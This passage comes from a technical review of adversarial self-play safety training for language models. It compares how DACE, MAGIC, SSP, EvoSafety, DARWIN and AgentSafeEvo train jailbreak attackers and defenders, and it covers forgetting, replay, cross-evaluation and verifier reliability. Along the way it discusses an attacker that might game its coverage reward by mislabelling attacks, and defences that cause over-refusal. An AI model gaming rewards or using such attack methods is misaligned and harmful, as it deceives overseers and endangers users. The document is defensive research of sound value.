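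$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(p_{+x}) - H(p)}{\max_b \big[H(p_{+b}) - H(p)\big]}\right)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the archive, $p_{+x}$ is the archive with the new attack x added, and $p_{+b}$ is the archive with an attack added to cell b. The fraction compares the evenness gained from this attack with the most that any single attack could add. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

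Suppose a small archive has four cells, with six attacks hidden in invoices, two in delivery notes, one in a letter and one in an email. Another invoice would make the archive less even, so its coverage reward is 0. A delivery note gets 0.40, and a letter or an email gets the full reward of 1. In an archive ten times as large, one more letter raises the entropy by only 0.012 instead of 0.080, but it still gets 1 because the reward is a fraction of the largest gain available. If the reward were the entropy gain itself, the incentive to explore would fade as the archive grew.

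An attack that fails still gets half the coverage reward, which also reduces the risk of disengagement. If all the attacks in a group fail but belong to different cells, their scores differ, so the attacker can at least learn which cells it has explored too little.

The table shows the share of 600 harmful requests for which each attacker succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o. The four other models are Gemini-2.5-Flash and the ordinary versions of three small open models.

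| Attacker | Average over four other models | Against its own defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.46% | – |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88% | 7.67% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33% | 3.83% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.46% | 4.50% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71% | 5.33% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was worse than an untrained one against each of the four models. Its training must have moved it towards attacks that don't work elsewhere, because disengagement alone would have meant an advantage of zero and left the attacker roughly as it was. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to strategy collapse, which is plausible. However, the comparison rests on one run, and Wen and colleagues had ended their own training of MAGIC after 200 steps.

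Both attackers look weak against their own defenders. The untrained attacker succeeded with 10.33% of the requests against DACE's defender, nearly twice as many as DACE's own attacker, which had trained with that defender. DACE's attacker was by far the strongest against other models, but judged by this result alone, it would seem to have learned nothing.

DACE's attacker also did well against much stronger models. Yu and colleagues placed each attacker inside four existing programs that search for attacks automatically, and ran them against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. DACE's attacker beat the untrained one in all eight combinations of program and target model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and beat MAGIC's in six. Absolute success rates were low, at 21% or less.

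### How much of this comes from the coverage reward?

Yu and colleagues also trained DACE without the coverage reward. Successful attacks then filled only about 35% of the grid throughout training, and the archive's normalised entropy ended at 0.52. With the reward, successful attacks filled the whole grid by step 200, and the entropy ended at 0.90. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without the reward barely improved the resulting defender. A standard set of attacks succeeded against it 19.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% without the grid and 6.8% with DACE's full system.

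There is less evidence that variety made the attacker stronger. Yu and colleagues don't report how the attacker trained without the coverage reward performs against the four other models. DACE also differs from MAGIC in its supervised examples and defender training, and its attacker was already about 20 points ahead at step 150.

By the paper's own definition of collapse, the two attackers hardly differ. In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the grid and MAGIC's 46%, but their normalised entropies were 0.72 and 0.71. Attackers that spread their attacks evenly over about 32 and 29 cells, respectively, would have the same entropies. DACE's attacker seems to have rarely visited most of the additional cells it reached. The archive looks more balanced than the attacker because it keeps successes from earlier in training. Coverage and entropy can lead to different conclusions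 about the same attacker, so anyone claiming that an attacker has avoided collapse should report both.

### Attacks outside the grid

The coverage reward depends on a list that people wrote before training began. All ten styles concern the wording of a single message, so the fraudulent invoice, which reaches the assistant as a document, has no separate cell. Yu and colleagues also removed one kind of harm, the abuse of code-running tools, because their defender has no tools. An attacker trained this way may explore the grid thoroughly but get no extra reward for looking beyond it.

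They answer that an attack outside the grid is "unrewarded, not unreachable". The attacker can write any text, and if an unlisted kind of attack succeeds, the system stores it and trains the defender on it. This is true, but the attacker has to name a valid cell every time or lose its format reward. Its best option for a new kind of attack is therefore to label it with an existing cell. If that cell is full, the attack earns no coverage reward, and if it is sparse, the attack earns a reward for a style it doesn't have.

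The attacker could also cheat by naming a sparse cell and writing one of its usual attacks. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's 94% to 96% of the time, and the mismatches earned no more coverage reward than the matches. This is good evidence against cheating, but it also suggests that the attacker seldom wrote anything the grid doesn't describe, as we would expect if the objection were right.

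A grid can also miss narrowing within its cells. In one of the three earlier runs, Tava found that the attacker's mix of strategies became more even while attacks of the same kind on the same request became more alike, so a count of cells would have shown an improvement. Embeddings can detect this and need no list, but an attacker could earn an embedding-based reward by rewording the same trick, which is why Yu and colleagues chose a grid. Average similarity between texts was almost the same for MAGIC's attacks (0.331) as for DACE's (0.326), despite the large difference in coverage. Using both kinds of measure would make narrowing harder to miss, though both could still miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

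Developers can add cells when they learn of a new kind of attack. An empty cell offers the full coverage reward, so training strongly encourages the attacker to try it. But with the same total number of attempts, a larger grid leaves fewer for each cell. Distinguishing five places where an attack might be hidden, such as a message, a document or a web page, would turn 120 cells into 600, each with a fifth as many attempts. Yu and colleagues haven't tested an expanded grid.

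## Why do defenders forget old attacks, and what helps them remember?

An attacker that keeps finding new kinds of attack, as DACE's coverage reward encourages, gives the defender more to learn and more to lose. In the invoice example, the company might train its assistant on delivery notes and letters for months and then discover that the original invoice trick works again. This is adversarial forgetting. Yu and colleagues measure it with the statistic

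$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

Here $H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded against the defender at step $t_0$, and $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack x gets an unsafe response from the defender at step t. By this definition, the defender has forgotten if F exceeds a small positive tolerance, meaning the old attacks work better now than when they were new.

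This definition misses many cases that most people would call forgetting. The set contains only attacks that succeeded, so their ASR starts high and has little room to rise. Suppose the invoice trick succeeds 80% of the time at first, 5% after the assistant trains on it, and 45% some rounds later. F is then 45 − 80 = −35 points, which counts as no forgetting, although the assistant has lost more than half of what it learned. Comparing the latest result with the defender's best one would give a loss of 40 points.

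### How new lessons undo old ones

Each training step adjusts the defender's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does, on the current batch of prompts. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient for the new attacks, the direction in which their loss rises fastest, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient for an old attack. A small step of size η against $g_{\text{new}}$ changes the loss on the old attack by about

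$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two attacks require similar changes to the model, the product is positive and training on the new attack also helps against the old one. If the changes conflict, the product is negative and the training weakens resistance to the old attack.

Forgetting is more likely to go unnoticed because the attacker moves on once the defender resists invoice attacks, and invoices then disappear from the training batch. If all the prompts in a batch use the same few tricks, they also push the model in similar directions, so small losses on an old attack can add up instead of cancelling out. Harmless prompts may contribute too, since an assistant that learns to accept honest letters about new bank accounts might also start to accept such notices in invoices.

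Replay, which means training again on stored attacks, puts the old attacks back into the batch. If they make up a share ρ of it, the change becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\big[(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\rho\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\big]$$

The second term always reduces the loss on the old attack. If $\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2$ is 1 and the product of the gradients is −0.3, replay outweighs the damage once the replayed share ρ exceeds 23%. DACE trains its defender on 64 new prompts and 32 replayed ones at each step, so ρ is 33%. But with thousands of stored attacks, each one is rarely replayed, so replaying one attack also has to help against similar attacks that are not in the batch.

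Under GRPO, replaying old attacks mostly repairs forgetting after it has begun, because a replayed attack has almost no effect if the defender resists it in all four of its responses. If the defender gives an unsafe response one time in ten, 34% of replays will produce at least one unsafe response among the four.

### Measuring the loss

The evidence in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* is indirect. Its system, Safety Self-Play (SSP), replays stored failures. Without the store, the attacker's and defender's rewards swung around 0.5, one rising as the other fell, with no upward trend. The paper attributes this to a cycle of catastrophic forgetting.

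The reward curves can't establish that. SSP defines the attacker's reward as 1 minus the defender's, so the two curves have to mirror each other. Two evenly matched sides would also produce rewards around 0.5. With the store, both rewards rose. They can't both rise on the same exchanges, so at least part of the rise must come from averaging the two roles over different cases. Running old attacks against later defenders would be a better test.

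SSP's defenders did become harder to attack with replay. The table gives average success rates for six published attack methods against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of SSP | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7% |
| Without replay | 5.1% |
| Replay of randomly chosen failures | 4.2% |
| Replay of failures chosen by priority | 2.0% |

Self-play without replay accounts for most of the improvement. Replaying failures by priority helped more here than replaying them at random, but with another model, Mistral3-8B, random replay did slightly better against three of the six methods. These figures don't isolate the effect of forgetting, because extra practice on difficult cases could help even a defender that forgets nothing.

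Yu and colleagues come closer to a direct measurement. For each of three points in training, they took 4,000 attacks that DACE had archived around that point and ran them against the final defender from the same run.

| Version of DACE | Attacks from about step 100 | From about step 200 | From about step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.29% | 7.75% | 8.13% |
| Without replay | 24.48% | 20.09% | 12.76% |
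| Without the coverage reward | 9.36% | 11.24% | 11.72% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked almost twice as often as the newest, but with replay they worked slightly less often than the newest. Removing the coverage reward had a much smaller effect, so the weakness against old attacks seems to come specifically from the missing replay.

These figures are success rates at the end of training, not values of F. They don't show how well the defender resisted the attacks earlier in training, so some of the 24.48% could be attacks it had never learned to resist. I think forgetting is the more likely explanation for most of the gap, since a defender that was simply improving would normally do better against older attacks. But each version ran only once and faced its own set of attacks.

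The complete system had also trained on some of the attacks in this test, but it can't have memorised all 4,000. The 300 steps are divided between attacker and defender, so the defender had about 100 steps after step 100. At 32 replays per step, that is about 3,200 replays, and some of those were of newer attacks. Some of the protection must therefore have carried over from the replayed attacks to others.

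### Deciding what to replay

SSP stores an attack when the defender's reward for it is below 0.5. It gives each stored attack the priority

$$(1-\bar r)+\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the defender's latest reward on that attack, n is the number of times SSP has replayed it, and N is the number of attacks in the store. The first part favours attacks that the defender handles badly, and the second favours those it has seldom practised. SSP deletes an attack as soon as one replay earns a reward of at least 0.5. The store settles at around 80 cases for each role, most of them recent.

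This rule suits a list of unsolved problems better than a long-term memory, because the defender gets no further practice on a case once it has solved it. A lucky response can also remove an attack that is still dangerous. If an attack works a quarter of the time and SSP tests one response, the attack has about a 75% chance of being deleted at its first replay.

DACE keeps a record of how uncertain it is about each attack. Every stored attack has two counts, s for successes and f for failures, and the system works as follows:

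1. It adds each new successful attack with the counts (1, 0).
2. At the start of every round, it multiplies all counts by 0.9. Old evidence gradually loses weight because the defender has changed since the system collected it.
3. For each attack, it treats the chance of success as an unknown number with the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). This is called the posterior, and it is wide when the counts are small and narrow when they are large. Its average, the estimated threat, is

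$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

4. It draws one random number from each attack's distribution and replays the attacks with the 32 highest draws. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours attacks that look dangerous but gives uncertain ones a chance too.
5. The defender writes four responses to each replayed attack. If any of them is unsafe, s goes up by 1. Otherwise, f goes up by 1.
6. It deletes an attack if the estimated threat is below 0.45 and the two counts add up to more than 2.

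The table follows one attack that the defender successfully resists in two consecutive rounds.

| Event | s | f | Estimated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the store | 1 | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| A new round begins | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66 |
| First replay: all four responses are safe | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9/3.9 ≈ 0.49 |
| Another round begins | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.81/3.71 ≈ 0.49 |
| Second replay: all four responses are safe | 0.81 | 1.9 | 1.81/4.71 ≈ 0.38 |

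After the first replay, the attack stays because its estimate is above 0.45 and its counts add up to only 1.9. After the second, it meets both conditions for deletion. One passage in the paper gives a higher minimum number of refusals, but the stated rule deletes the attack at this point. An attack that works a quarter of the time has about a 10% chance of never succeeding in two replays of four responses each. For one that works a tenth of the time, the chance is 43%, so DACE can still delete weak but real threats.

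Thompson sampling may also rarely replay some attacks that the system keeps. Suppose the store is at its limit of 4,000 attacks and the defender has never resisted most of them in a replay. In a typical step, sampling would draw a number above 0.99 for between 55 and 80 of these, more than enough to fill all 32 places. The attack in the table has only about a 0.03% chance of getting such a high number after its first replay, and only about a 0.12% chance after five more rounds of decay. The system would therefore store the attack but hardly ever use it to check whether the defender had forgotten.

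The success rates of old attacks are much better evidence that replay works than the store's average estimated threat. Yu and colleagues cite this average, which stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 instead of falling towards 0.5, to argue that replay keeps the evidence fresh. But without replay, the estimate for an attack falls slowly, from 0.67 to 0.58 over nine rounds of decay, so a store of attacks of different ages would also average a little over 0.6 if none were replayed.

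Replay's benefit also seems to depend on having varied attacks to store. Adding replay to MAGIC, without DACE's other changes, lowered the success rate of a standard set of attacks only from 19.8% to 17.8%. Removing it from the complete DACE system raised the rate from 6.8% to 16.0%. The store needs little memory. Replay mainly adds computation, because the defender responds to 96 prompts per step instead of 64, which increases the number of responses in each round by about 25%.

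### Memory outside the model

With replay, the defender still holds what it has learned in its weights. Another approach is to keep the lessons in a separate store and look them up when needed. EvoSafety, the system in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, leaves the main model frozen and gives both sides of its training loop an external memory. The attacker's memory is a library of skills, each with a description of a strategy and a program that uses it to rewrite a request. The defender's memory is a bank of past attack prompts.

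When a request arrives, EvoSafety finds the two most similar attacks in the bank. A small auxiliary model with 3 billion parameters takes these attacks and the request as input and writes a short safety prefix. In "Steer" mode, EvoSafety puts this prefix before the request to make the main model more careful. In "Guard" mode, it blocks the request if the prefix indicates that the main model should refuse.

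Safety training can't make the frozen model forget anything, and developers can add a new attack to the bank without retraining or use the same defence with another model. EvoSafety's drop in attack success rate from 12.54% to 2.31% on Llama-3.1-70B came from taking in new attacks. Testing memory would instead mean adding many new attacks and checking whether the defence still stopped the old ones.

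An attack in the bank helps only if the system retrieves it. A reworded invoice fraud may resemble two unrelated attacks more than its own original, and near-copies of one popular attack can fill both retrieval slots. Retrieval can also cause over-refusal. The bank contains only attacks, so the system is likely to retrieve two fraudulent notices when a supplier honestly reports a new bank account. EvoSafety rewards its auxiliary model for leaving harmless requests alone, but the harmless examples in this training are school maths problems, which look nothing like attacks.

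Storage is the smallest concern. If each attack needs a list of 1,000 numbers for the similarity search, a million attacks take up about 4 gigabytes, plus their text. Delay is a bigger concern because every request, harmless or not, has to wait for the search and for the auxiliary model to write its prefix.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) store only the attacker's memory outside the weights. They argue that repeatedly fine-tuning an attacker takes a lot of resources and may make it forget strategies that used to work. Their attacker instead draws on a pool of explicit strategies. It collects these from public sources, combines and mutates them, and revises them after failures. A new strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the existing ones and succeeds often enough against a test model.

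The attacker can apply up to three strategies in a row, so a pool of 200 gives about 200³ = 8 million sequences. If an attempt fails, the attacker chooses the next strategy using a table of transition scores, which records how well each strategy tends to work after another.

The defender is a separate guardrail that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It learns by updating its weights on harmful and harmless prompts, in both disguised and original form. Qi and colleagues start each round from the previous round's guardrail to "retain historical robustness". New training can still overwrite what the guardrail learned earlier, and the training objective contains no term for stored attacks.

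The strategy pool may make up for some of this. If the guardrail forgets an old strategy, the attacker may still reuse it from the pool, and any success then becomes training data. This works like replay only when the attacker chooses that strategy. Qi and colleagues report that the final guardrail catches 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine benchmarks, but that average doesn't show whether it resists the attacks from its own early rounds.

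DARWIN avoids EvoSafety's delay for users because the deployed guardrail doesn't retrieve from the pool. Training is slower instead, because the attacker may need several attempts at every prompt. DARWIN's retrieval errors also differ from EvoSafety's. The attacker may pick a poor strategy, and the similarity check may reject a useful variation because it looks too much like an existing one. The transition table grows with the square of the number of strategies in the pool, but 200 strategies need only 40,000 entries.

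### When a defender stops learning

A defender can also stall because it has become worse at learning, a problem that Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied in neural networks as loss of plasticity. After long training on changing tasks, a network may learn a new task more slowly or less well than a newly initialized one would. This is separate from forgetting, which is the loss of what a network has already learned, so a defender could have either problem without the other.

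Replay doesn't directly address loss of plasticity, and running stored attacks against the final defender can't detect it. One way to measure it would be to train a first-round defender and a last-round defender on the same new attacks for the same number of steps, then compare their progress. The attacks would have to be about equally difficult for both at the start. The comparison would also help distinguish loss of plasticity from disengagement. If neither defender improves, the rewards may contain too little information to learn from. If only the last-round defender fails to improve, loss of plasticity is the more likely cause.

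It is unclear whether anyone has measured loss of plasticity in the safety training of language models. DACE's results don't show whether its defender loses plasticity, because they measure how well it resists attacks, not how quickly it learns to resist new ones. DACE also ran for only 300 steps, whereas R²AI would need years of updates.

To reduce forgetting, Wang and colleagues started each new defender from the same original model. This would also keep loss of plasticity from building up between rounds. But the developer would have to teach each new defender every important lesson again, which would take more training as the archive grows.

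## Do trained defenders withstand attacks they have not seen?

Replaying stored attacks can show whether a defender has forgotten them, but outside attackers will also use attacks the system has not stored. The current attacker's success rate against the current defender is no better a measure of resistance to unseen attacks, because it depends on the strength of both.

If attacks on the invoice assistant succeed 30% of the time in every round for a year, we can't tell from that rate whether the attacker and the assistant have improved. Both may have improved equally, stopped learning or got worse, or the attacker may be returning to invoices every third round, as it did with the small filters. Researchers who simulate evolution call this ambiguity the Red Queen problem, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. Cliff and Miller discussed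 it in 1995 as an obstacle to measuring progress in such simulations.

### Separating the attacker's progress from the defender's

Cross-evaluation, which tests attackers from every round against defenders from every round, gets around the problem. Let $a_{ij}$ be the success rate of attacker i against defender j, where 1 stands for the start of training and 2 for the end. Then

$$a_{22}-a_{11}=\underbrace{(a_{21}-a_{11})}_{\text{change of attacker}}+\underbrace{(a_{22}-a_{21})}_{\text{change of defender}}$$

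The effect of changing the attacker is measured on the old defender, and the effect of changing the defender is measured with the new attacker. If both sides improve, the two effects have opposite signs and can almost cancel.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that show this. Its attacker writes whole tasks for an agent, including the user's request and the tools' descriptions and outputs, so unlike MAGIC's attacker, it could invent the fraudulent invoice. The defender gains 1 point if it stays safe and loses 1 if it doesn't. It also gains or loses 1 point depending on whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score over several attempts.

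This reward has a flaw that the system tries to correct. Suppose the defender makes four attempts at each of three tasks. At a payment task, it fails on both counts every time and always scores −2. At a calendar task, it scores 2 twice and −2 twice. At an email task, it stays safe every time but finishes only twice, so it scores 2 twice and 0 twice. The payment task earns the attacker the most but gives the defender no differences in score to learn from. AgentSafeEvo therefore gives each task a weight:

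$$w_i = 1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on task i, $\bar\sigma$ is the average of these deviations, and λ sets how strongly the deviations affect the weights. The deviations are 0 for the payment task, 2 for the calendar task and 1 for the email task. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The system applies these weights to the updates of both the attacker and the defender.

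Wang and colleagues cross-evaluated the two sides on 100 starting tasks that they had kept out of training:

| | Untrained defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker before co-evolution | 55.81% | below 49.82% |
| Final attacker | 92.59% | 49.82% |

The upper right figure must be below 49.82% because later attackers did better against every defender. The attacker gained about 37 points against the same defender (left column), while the defender's training lowered the same attacker's success rate by about 43 points (bottom row). A developer who compared only the matched pairs, 55.81% at the start and 49.82% at the end, would have seen the defender improve by just six points.

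The defender has become much harder to attack, but 49.82% of the final attacker's attempts still succeed, which matters to anyone deciding whether to give the defender access to a bank account. After co-evolution, the attacker also succeeded more often against other models. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

Yu and colleagues tested DACE's attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender, but every attacker succeeded less often against later defenders. When the attacker and defender came from the same round, the attacker succeeded on 1.56% to 3.44% of requests (5 to 11 of the 320). Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded on at most 1.88% of requests against later defenders.

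DACE's defender isn't necessarily safer than AgentSafeEvo's, even though these rates are far lower, because DACE's attacker only rewrites single messages, while AgentSafeEvo's can tamper with everything an agent reads. The rates also depend on the verifier. DACE's tests use Qwen3Guard by default. When GPT-4o judged the same defender on the same 320 requests, with no attacker rewriting them, it classified 12.19% of the responses as unsafe.

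Cross-evaluation can also miss a defender's weaknesses, because all the attackers come from one training run. If none of them has learned a certain kind of attack, every cell in the table will be low even if that attack would work. DACE's results suggest this can happen, since an untrained attacker did better against DACE's defender than DACE's own attacker did.

### Three defenders on harder tests

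Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and DACE have all trained Qwen2.5-7B, and researchers have tested the resulting defenders on attacks from outside their training.

WildJailbreak, the source of several earlier figures for DACE, is the benchmark most similar to the training data. All three systems took their training requests from another part of the same collection. The test set contains 2,000 harmful requests, each already disguised and written as a single message.

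AutoDAN-Turbo searches for attacks and builds up its own strategies as it goes. Of the five search programs Yu and colleagues used, it was the most successful against the untrained model.

X-Teaming plans an attack over several exchanges and adapts it to the replies, so no single message has to reveal its purpose. It tries ten strategies for each of 158 requests, and the attack counts as successful on a request if any strategy works. DACE trained only on single messages, so this test differs most from its defender's training.

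The table gives attack success rates. The last column shows the relative reduction in that rate from the untrained model to DACE.

| Test | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE | Reduction with DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 90% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% | 43% |
| X-Teaming | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% | 17% |

The systems rank in the same order in every row, but the benefit shrinks sharply. MAGIC's benefit also falls, from 72% on WildJailbreak to 27% and 10%, and Self-RedTeam's falls from 37% to 11% and 5%.

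Part of this decline comes from differences in how the tests are scored. Qwen3Guard judged WildJailbreak, while GPT-4o judged AutoDAN-Turbo. With GPT-4o judging WildJailbreak too, DACE's reduction there is 61% instead of 90%. X-Teaming's score also understates the improvement because it allows ten tries. The share of individual strategies that worked fell from 50.7% to 37.5%, a reduction of 26%. On these fairer measures, DACE's reduction is 61% on WildJailbreak, 43% on AutoDAN-Turbo and 26% on X-Teaming. Some of what the defender learned carries over to attacks it never practised against, but less carries over when those attacks are less like the ones in its training.

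DACE's defender also resists some requests consistently. All ten strategies failed on 33 of the 158 requests. If each strategy had an independent 37.5% chance of success, all ten would fail on only about 1% of requests.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the least favourable result of the three models Yu and colleagues trained. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate against DACE's defender fell after training from 79.1% to 22.8% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 59.7% to 22.8% with Llama-3.1-8B.

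### How reliable is the comparison?

The verifier affects the size of DACE's lead as well as the absolute rates. Yu and colleagues had two other judges reassess the WildJailbreak results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Verifier | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 56.8% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 40.1% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

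DACE leads MAGIC by 13 points according to Qwen3Guard, 21 according to WildGuard and half a point according to GPT-4o. Half a point is about ten requests out of 2,000, too few to establish a difference. DACE's lead according to GPT-4o is clearer on other tests, such as HarmBench's ready-made attacks, where 12.1% succeeded against DACE's defender and 17.1% against MAGIC's.

Qwen3Guard also supplied the training reward for MAGIC and DACE, and Yu and colleagues call the near-zero success rates an artefact of using the same judge for training and evaluation. One of their own experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They trained another DACE defender with WildGuard's verdicts, and its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 7.4% when judged by Qwen3Guard. A defender can therefore have a very low attack success rate under Qwen3Guard without having had a chance to learn that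 judge's weaknesses. Qwen3Guard may be more lenient towards borderline responses, which make up more of what remains once a defender refuses the obvious cases.

Self-RedTeam may be somewhat better than the table suggests. Yu and colleagues copied the main results for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC from the MAGIC paper. For the Qwen models, Wen and colleagues had tested released versions of Self-RedTeam themselves. With WildGuard as judge, they measured 56.8% on WildJailbreak for the 7-billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues had reported 48.9%. An error of eight points would not change the ranking.

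For Llama-3.1-8B, Wen and colleagues copied Liu and colleagues' published figures, which came from WildGuard, whereas Qwen3Guard judged MAGIC. Yu and colleagues' tables may also contain a copying error. For the untrained Llama model and MAGIC's version of it, the tables give identical figures under both verifiers in 19 of 22 places. Two independent classifiers are unlikely to agree that often, especially since they differ by 27 points on MAGIC's Qwen defender. The Qwen comparison is more reliable.

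Random variation between training runs is a smaller concern. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, DACE's rate on WildJailbreak ranged from 6.2% to 7.6%, and MAGIC's ranged from 18.1% to 21.2%. However, the results for AutoDAN-Turbo and the attacker comparisons come from single runs.

### Overfitting to the training attacker

A defender that always faces the same attacker may learn to recognise patterns in that attacker's prompts rather than harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found signs of this with Qwen2.5-14B. A defender they trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful responses in training, but 51.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded against it, compared with 27.2% against a defender trained by self-play.

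Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for agents, using four benchmarks that were not part of the agents' training. The defender in the middle column trained against an attacker that wrote new tasks throughout but never learned. Lower is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Frozen attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.11% | 31.01% | 17.84% |
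| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.37 | 30.00 | 6.53 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.20% | 6.71% | 6.18% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.43% | 38.64% | 31.25% |

AgentSafeEvo did best on all four benchmarks, but the defender trained against the frozen attacker improved nearly as much on AgentDojo, which tests prompt injections. On Agent-SafetyBench, AgentSafeEvo did 13.2 points better than that defender. Letting the attacker learn accounts for 8.1 of those points, and the task weights account for the other 5.1.

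MAGIC's results contradict this less than they first seem to, because the defender that resisted more attacks did so partly by refusing more. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker, WildJailbreak's success rate against the defender was 12.7%, compared with 19.8% for the full system. But that defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the full system answered 94.5%.

### The cost to usefulness

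For Qwen2.5-7B, the full systems kept these drawbacks small. GPQA, in the table, is a set of difficult science questions. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| XSTest questions answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
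| GPQA questions correct | 34.2% | 30.1% | 30.8% | 32.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2 comparisons won | 33.7% | 34.3% | 33.2% | 36.0% |

All three lost a little on GPQA, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. The losses varied more with other models. Training Qwen2.5-14B with MAGIC lowered the share of XSTest questions it answered from 93.6% to 88.8%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.1% to 31.0%. In Liu and colleagues' own test, training Llama-3.1-8B with Self-RedTeam lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 24.7% to 21.4%.

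AgentSafeEvo's defender also improved at some ordinary tasks. Its accuracy rose from 30.28% to 43.72% on ALFWorld, which tests planning in a simulated household, and from 21.84% to 48.04% on ToolHop, where an agent has to combine several tools. Its accuracy stayed about the same on a test of single function calls. The gains probably came from practice with tools, because every attack is embedded in a task that requires them. The defender trained against the frozen attacker also improved on ToolHop, reaching 39.43%.

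Choosing the version with the lowest attack success rate would have lost much of the gain in task accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied the task weights only to the attacker, the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench fell further, from 17.84% to 14.13%, but accuracy on ALFWorld dropped to 29.05%, slightly below the untrained model's.

### When the attacker moves second

WildJailbreak's attacks existed before these defenders did. A real attacker can study the finished defender first and then look for what works. In symbols, the vulnerability of a defender D is

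$$\mathrm{ASR}^*(D)=\max_{A}\;\mathrm{ASR}(A,D)$$

where A ranges over all the attackers that someone could build with the available time, money and access. Each attacker that developers test gives only a lower bound on this number.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, get past language models' existing protections against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In DACE's HarmBench results, with GPT-4o as judge, 12.1% of the benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter defender. AutoDAN-Turbo, which can keep trying against that particular defender, succeeded for 42.8% of requests.

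A defence can help against one attack method and fail against another. Self-Eval has a model examine its own answers for harm. In Wen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for disruptive strings of text, from 43.9% to 28.8%. But another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded more often with Self-Eval (89.1%) than without it (75.0%).

Programs such as AutoDAN-Turbo adapt by searching. A more demanding test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, starting from an early version that has learned nothing from the previous rounds. The main tests of Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, DACE and AgentSafeEvo don't include this step. Nor does OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6, in which GPT-Red could query the new model but didn't train further. Our example of this test therefore comes from a board game.

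### Nine rounds of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo does not recognise the danger. One of the paper's authors learned to win this way without a computer's help.

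KataGo's developers responded by including such positions in its training, and the improved program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained the attacker further (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024), and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then loses a much larger fight. The main developer added both attacks to the training in February 2024. Another attacker, using a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May version.

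Tseng and colleagues also ran their own co-evolution loop, with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

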